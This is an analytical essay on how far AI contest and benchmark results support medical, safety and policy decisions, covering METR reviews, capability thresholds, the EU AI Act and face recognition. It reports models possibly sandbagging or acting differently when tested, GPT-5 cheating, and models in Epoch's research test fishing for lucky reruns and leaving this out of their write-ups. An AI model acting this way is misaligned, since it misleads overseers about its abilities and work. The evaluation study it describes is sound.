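A contest can rank only the systems that enter, and its subject depends on who has data to share. *AI competitions as infrastructures of power in medical imaging*, a study of 118 contests, finds that the hosting platforms require substantial financial resources, which limits who can hold a contest. Varoquaux and Cheplygina found many public datasets and contests on lung scans but only one contest on mammograms, so a company that excels at reading mammograms would have had few chances to win. The effects extend to research.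 From 2016, around the time of Kaggle's lung contests, the share of AI papers on lung cancer rose substantially, with no similar rise among medical papers on cancer.

Some companies stay out of competitions to keep their methods secret. Maier-Hein and colleagues would like competitors to release their software, because otherwise it is hard to tell why the winner won, but they concede that this could be a problem for companies. A firm has little reason to reveal a method that gives it an advantage for a small prize. University researchers have more reason to enter because they gain a publication.

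The winners of medical contests tend to be researchers. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, the typical leader of a winning team in 2021 was a computer scientist with a doctorate and five years' experience in medical image analysis. Such a researcher may build the best system, but a hospital also needs a supplier that can obtain regulatory approval, connect the software to its scanners and provide support when something breaks. This takes money and staff. A company that already sells to hospitals has both, along with a supply of scans that its rivals can't use.

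These extra requirements weaken the link between winning and leading in the market. Suppose contest scores correlate at 0.7 with field capability, and field capability correlates at 0.5 with market success. If contest scores are related to success only through capability, they correlate with success at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The higher-scoring of two contestants then has about a 61% chance of being the more successful. A win can also help directly, by attracting investors and recruits, which would raise that chance somewhat.

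### The case for competitions

Despite all these problems, contest scores generally don't drop sharply on new data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the public and private parts of the test data in 120 Kaggle contests. Entrants had seen only their public scores during the contest, so overfitting would have left their private scores clearly lower.

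In most contests the two scores were nearly the same. Even a contest with more than 35,000 submissions showed no large gap between them. The best entries had the most opportunity to overfit, but they typically lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, and five had larger gaps. One of the five had not divided its data at random, three had tiny test sets, and the last had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Based on these contests, the researchers suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, which is 500 times the median in the medical imaging contests.

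An idea from Arora and Zhang, described in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), offers a plausible explanation for why repeated testing does so little harm. They propose measuring how much information it would take to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test. If a short description is enough, the model can't contain many memorised test answers.

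The Kaggle findings are compatible with those from medical imaging because the former concern scores and the latter concern rankings. If hundreds of entrants have almost identical scores, random changes of half a point can reorder them completely while leaving every score nearly right. Roelofs and colleagues give this as their reason for studying scores rather than ranks. Kaggle's scores are usually good estimates of accuracy on similar data, even when the order of the leading entries is mostly luck.

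Sculley and colleagues, who write from Kaggle, were "deeply surprised" by how little overfitting there was. They consider competitions the best available guard against leaked test answers, because a new contest can use unpublished questions and score everyone before the answers spread. A public benchmark can't do this for long. The argument is sound, although Kaggle benefits if people accept it. But it only addresses whether leaked answers inflate scores, and Sculley and colleagues leave the link between contest scores and real-world performance for further study.

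The usual alternative to a contest is a paper in which researchers test their own method against older ones. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) finds that more than 80% of papers introducing a new method claim that it beats the others. In 86% of papers on classifying images and 53% of those on outlining structures, the chance that the claim was false exceeded 5%. The evidence in those papers fell short of a common standard, though this doesn't show that most of the claims were false. A contest at least stops entrants from choosing their own test data and picking weak rivals for comparison.

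### Do competitions produce useful models?

In *AI competitions don't produce useful models* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner argues that luck can decide who wins a contest. The piece responded to the release of a large set of brain scans for a contest on detecting bleeding. It compares a contest to 100 people who each flip a fair coin ten times. About five will get at least eight heads, and each might conclude that their coin is special. Limiting every team to one entry doesn't help, because 100 teams with one entry each have as many chances of a lucky result as one team with 100 entries.

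In the contest on collapsed lungs, the top two entries differed by 0.0014 on the Dice scale. Oakden-Rayner estimated that confirming such a small difference would take about 920,000 cases, but the dataset had roughly 3,200. After a correction for the number of entries, the winner could be distinguished only from the teams in 192nd place and below.

These numbers are too pessimistic, and Oakden-Rayner later described them as illustrations rather than accurate estimates. The calculation appears to treat the two systems as if they were tested on different patients, but they were tested on the same ones, so much of the chance variation in their scores was shared. If the correlation between their errors was 0.75, a quarter as many cases would be enough. That is still 230,000 cases, so the contest could not identify the best system.

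But a model can be useful without being the best. If the top 100 systems are about equally good, a hospital can choose the one that is cheapest or easiest to install. In the coin example, nobody has any skill, whereas the Kaggle results show that systems with clearly better scores are usually better on new data from the same source. Oakden-Rayner's argument is a strong reason not to pay extra for a first-place finish, but it gives little reason to avoid using contests to find a group of good systems.

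The 2022 stroke contest provides some of the best evidence on whether those systems work on patients elsewhere. Its organisers, de la Rosa and colleagues, worked with the top three teams to combine their systems into one, DeepISLES, and tested it on 1,685 scans from outside the contest. It beat the previous leading model by 7.4% on the Dice score and 12.6% on a measure of how many areas of damage it found. In a blind comparison, specialists preferred its outlines to those drawn by people. The organisers were judging the value of their own contest, and they tested a combination built afterwards rather than the winning entry. Even so, the result is good evidence that competitions can produce useful systems.

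Success on this scale is probably unusual. The organisers of the 80 contests in 2021 told Eisenmann and colleagues that 43% of the winning systems improved on the best existing methods, but only 11% fully solved the problem they were built for.

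## What competition results can support in safety and policy decisions

Governments and AI companies use test scores to judge whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network on its own, and to judge who is ahead. These questions are easy to confuse, but the first depends on absolute ability and the second on rank. A place on a leaderboard can't answer either by itself.

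A model's rank in a contest doesn't show whether it is dangerous, because all of the entrants, or none of them, might be able to carry out a serious cyberattack. Some scores measure only how models compare with each other. For example, adding 100 points to every model's Chatbot Arena rating would leave every predicted vote unchanged, so no fixed rating can mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

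A rank gives some indication of who is ahead, but only among the systems tested and on the tasks in that test. For example, OpenAI's best mathematical results in 2026 came from models that were unavailable to the public and absent from all public rankings.

### How companies turn scores into thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the highest level is "Critical". A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

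Nobody can directly test whether a model could carry out a real attack, because that would mean attacking systems that people depend on. Developers use easier tests instead. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task is probably some way from being able to do the real one. Passing is an early warning that the model needs closer study, but it doesn't prove that the model could do the real task.

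Government institutes run some of these tests, such as the AI Security Institute's attacks on simulated networks, but the model's developer decides what the results mean for its own threshold. GPT-6 Astra's success on the hardest network is strong evidence of ability, but OpenAI still has to judge whether a network without defenders is close enough to the well-defended systems in its threshold definition.

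The company making that judgement has a stake in the answer, so outside review matters. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of AI automating AI research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, and because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

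### Errors in both directions

A test can miss an ability that a model has, often because of weak elicitation. Better software alone took GLM 5.2 past the Olympiad's gold cutoff, and a safety test that used only the weaker set-up would have badly underestimated the model. Attackers can also spend months improving their tools, while testers may have only a few weeks before a release.

A model or its developer might also hold back deliberately. Contest organisers rarely have to worry about this, because entrants want high scores. But a low score on a safety test can spare a company expensive obligations, and a model that detects signs of testing may behave differently than it would in use.

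METR looked for this problem before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Both checks depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and reviewing a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. METR expected more capable models to require considerable further work.

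The same review found many cases of cheating by GPT-5. Cheating causes the opposite error, overstating ability, because a model that passes by exploiting a loophole may be unable to do the task. An easy setting can also overstate ability, as when a simulated company has no security team. A model that suspects it is being tested could score too low by hiding an ability, or too high by attempting an attack that it would refuse to carry out against a real company.

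### How much one test changes the odds

These errors limit how much anyone can learn from a single result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model can do some dangerous task. A test for this ability has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning it detects the ability in 60% of the models that have it. Its specificity is 95%, so it clears 95% of the models that don't.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the ability. The test would detect it in 60 and miss it in 40. Among the other 900, it would raise a false alarm for 45 and clear 855. The chance that a model has the ability is then

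- after a negative test: 40 / (40 + 855) = 4.5%
- after a positive test: 60 / (60 + 45) = 57%

A negative result cuts the risk by only a little more than half, so "the model failed the test" is much less reassuring than it sounds. A positive result makes the danger more likely than not, but far from certain.

The table shows the effects of better elicitation, which raises sensitivity, and of an undefended setting, which lowers specificity because models that would fail against a real target can succeed there.

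| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of danger after a negative | Chance of danger after a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 95% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Better elicitation | 90% | 95% | 1.2% | 67% |
| Undefended setting | 60% | 70% | 6.0% | 18% |

Whether 4.5% is low enough depends on what a mistake would cost. If safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage from a dangerous model, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1/50, or 2%. A negative result on the original test still leaves that chance above 2%, but a negative result on the test with better elicitation can bring it below 2%.

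A second test of the original kind would also help, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two independent negative results would reduce the risk to 1.9%. The second result would add very little if both tests used the same weak software or the model identified both as tests.

The starting estimate matters just as much. If a model's predecessor had nearly succeeded, a starting estimate of 50% might be more reasonable than 10%. The same negative result would then lower the estimated risk to 30%.

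### Can models invent new training methods?

AI companies treat the automation of AI research as a danger in itself, because each model could help build the next one faster than people can check it. Programming and mathematics benchmarks differ greatly from AI research, so some researchers have tried to test models on such research more directly.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test from Epoch AI. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. The models had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Owen and Bye compared the results with those of a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which people had developed a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

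Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous measure, but it made training much slower. Its share fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar running times and left out gains from outside the task's rules. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all, although the model had earned full marks on the 2026 Olympiad problems.

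Anyone who relied on the two models' write-ups would have greatly overestimated both models. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. This is another case of the winner's curse, produced here by entrants that were also reporting their own scores.

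Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several failed experiments. None of the models matched the original paper, even when they knew the answer, so they seem to have trouble carrying out ideas as well as thinking of them.

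The test used only one human method, a published one that had already worked. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. The results are therefore good evidence that these models couldn't reliably replace a successful research team, but weaker evidence about how they compare with an average researcher.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, chose jobs that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they use for people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later Epoch tested six models, including the two that top its index of benchmark scores, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable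 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The tests covered the work of one research group that compiles benchmark rankings. Its staff do an unusual mix of jobs, so other employers might get different results. But the tests show that a model can lead the group's rankings without being able to take over its staff's work.

### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

A model that can't replace a researcher may still make researchers much faster. METR tried to measure this effect at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR studied performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

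METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which gave a figure of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

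The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and estimated that AI's help might account for about 80% of the current acceleration. But it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. In informal polls, some employees guessed that AI was making them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight, which seems right because the employees had put little thought into them.

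The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic's models had improved more slowly than others in the earlier period, so some of the apparent acceleration may be catching up. A benchmark index covers tasks with clear answers, which most research doesn't have. METR said that AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training work independently.

Public scores would have given a different impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump, with Claude Mythos. That argument fails once unreleased models are included, but an outsider with a leaderboard couldn't have known that.

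Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual, although METR was free to say that the redactions mattered.

A factor of two was important because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration at about that level. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

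The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. If we treat METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution around 1.9, the true figure has about a 40% chance of being above 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible reading of the central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to its own threshold.

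METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

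The evidence could support that decision, since an early warning is meant to come before anyone is certain. It couldn't support a precise claim about how fast research is moving, and better numbers may be hard to get. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next study, on public models, describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

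### Benchmarks in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has made test scores part of a legal decision. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

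A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate other models based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmarks and evaluations as well as the model's size, its training data and how many businesses use it. Under *Recital 111*, part of the Act's introduction, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

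The problem is that the law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so it identifies potentially dangerous models by comparing them with other models.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out for the Commission's research service how to make the comparison. Their method combines a model's scores on several benchmarks:

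total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k

where s₁ to s_k are the scores and w₁ to w_k are weights. The weights come from principal component analysis, a way of finding the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. A model has high-impact capabilities if its total reaches that of a chosen reference model. As an illustration, they used GPT-4o as the reference and scored more than 30 models on four benchmarks.

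This is a sensible way to find out whether a model is near the frontier, because model rankings often hold across different tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite Salaudeen and Hardt's image experiments in support, though rankings of language models may be less stable. They say they aren't judging whether their method is suitable for identifying systemic risk.

It would miss some dangerous models. Suppose that the four benchmarks cover general knowledge, advanced science, mathematics and programming, with equal weights:

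| Model (invented) | Knowledge | Science | Mathematics | Programming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Model specialised in biology | 75 | 80 | 40 | 45 | 60 |

The specialised model falls well short of the reference, but it may be much more useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Vanschoren (2025) argues more generally, in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, that a model can score below the frontier on broad tests and still be dangerous at a specific task.

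The choice of reference model creates another problem. If the Commission kept GPT-4o, released in 2024, nearly every leading model would now qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, models and thresholds every six months. But if each update uses a stronger reference model, a model that qualified one year could no longer qualify the next, without losing any abilities. The risk from a model can fall if defences improve, but it doesn't fall just because a competitor has released something better.

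Unlike contest entrants, developers would also have a reason to score badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues list measures against deliberate low scoring and suggest adding private benchmarks, which would also help against contamination.

Vanschoren proposes using general scores only as a first filter. Models that score above a set level, and those intended for high-risk uses, would go on to more expensive tests of specific dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons. Human experts would also try to provoke harmful behaviour. This is a much better use of benchmarks than basing the final decision on them, but the later tests aren't ready to be relied on alone. Many cover only a narrow part of safety, and some contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

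According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models, so developers still had no official standard to meet. They can follow a code of practice instead, but this doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would.

### Claims about the gap between America and China

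American officials have used scores to argue both that Chinese models are behind and that they are a threat. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared several DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored highest on almost all of them.

In CAISI's security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

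The security results could support a warning against using those DeepSeek models for sensitive work, because they show a weakness that would matter to a buyer. The benchmark ranking doesn't support such a warning, because being worse than a rival at programming doesn't make a model dangerous to its users. Neither result justifies a conclusion about foreign AI in general or about later DeepSeek models.

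Analysts often express the gap between the two countries in months:

gap = date a Chinese model reaches a score − date an American model first reached it

How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the test and on which models are included. A Chinese developer that concentrates on programming might be three months behind on a programming benchmark and a year behind on a test of scientific knowledge. Qwen3.8 Max's tie with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index would suggest a small gap, but American companies had stronger unreleased models, and Chinese companies may have had some too. A ranking of public models is good evidence of what customers can buy, but much weaker evidence of what either country's laboratories can do.

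A congressional report in November 2026 relied more on evidence of use than on scores. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the Republican chairs of two House committees said American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

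Widespread use of a model is a reason to investigate it, because a hidden weakness would affect more people and take longer to remove. Neither popularity nor a high score shows whether a model has such a weakness. To decide which models to bar, the government would need security tests like CAISI's, run on the current versions in the set-ups that companies use. It might reasonably exclude a model from the most sensitive systems because nobody can inspect it well enough, even if no test had found a weakness.

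### Buying face recognition

Public buyers have relied on rankings for some time. Companies submit face recognition algorithms to NIST, which tests them on large collections of stored photographs and publishes the error rates. Suppliers quote their results when they bid for public contracts, and buyers can use these to draw up a shortlist.

NIST's face recognition tests are well suited to eliminating weak algorithms, since NIST runs every algorithm itself on photographs that the companies haven't seen. But the tests don't cover the whole system that a police force or border agency uses, which also includes cameras, lighting and staff who decide what to do about each match.

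Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera each day, and two of them are on a watchlist. If the system wrongly matches one person in 10,000 and recognises 90% of those on the list, it will produce about five false alarms a day and fewer than two correct ones, so roughly three in four alarms will be wrong. An algorithm slightly lower in the ranking, with one false match in 9,000 people, would add about one false alarm every two days. A badly placed camera that doubled the rate of false matches would add five every day. A buyer should therefore probably spend more effort on testing cameras than on choosing between the top few algorithms.

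An overall rank can also hide differences in error rates between groups of people. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST examined 189 algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The size of the difference varied greatly between algorithms, so a buyer could choose a fairer one from NIST's detailed results, but not from the main table alone.

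### Acting early or waiting for trials

Field evidence is better than a test score, but field evidence of harm may come only after the harm has occurred. The rapid gains on the AI Security Institute's test networks gave governments some notice of what models could do. A government that waited to count real break-ins before warning anyone would have wasted most of that notice.

Waiting for a field trial has a bigger downside when models improve faster. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, they will advance as much during a one-year trial as they used to in about two years, so the model tested would be obsolete by the end.

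The case for waiting is that scores have often been a poor guide to performance outside the test. The models at the top of Epoch's index couldn't do the work of Epoch's staff, and in the example with a 10% prior, 43% of positive results were false alarms. Rules based on false alarms also do harm. Vanschoren warns that an overly broad definition of risky models could disproportionately burden smaller companies. And if officials announce several dangers that never appear, people may ignore the next warning.

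How long to wait for more evidence should depend on what the decision would do and whether anyone could reverse it. A worrying score is enough to justify more testing, closer monitoring or a temporary limit on access, because the developer can lift these measures if the worry proves unfounded. A permanent ban needs stronger evidence, and so does releasing a model's weights, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Before releasing weights, the developer should have to show that the model is safe enough, and a single test that finds no danger wouldn't show that.

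Limited access can also provide the missing evidence from real-world use. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders time to use the model while most attackers couldn't. A police force buying face recognition has an easier choice because it loses little by waiting. It can run a six-month trial with its own cameras before signing a contract.
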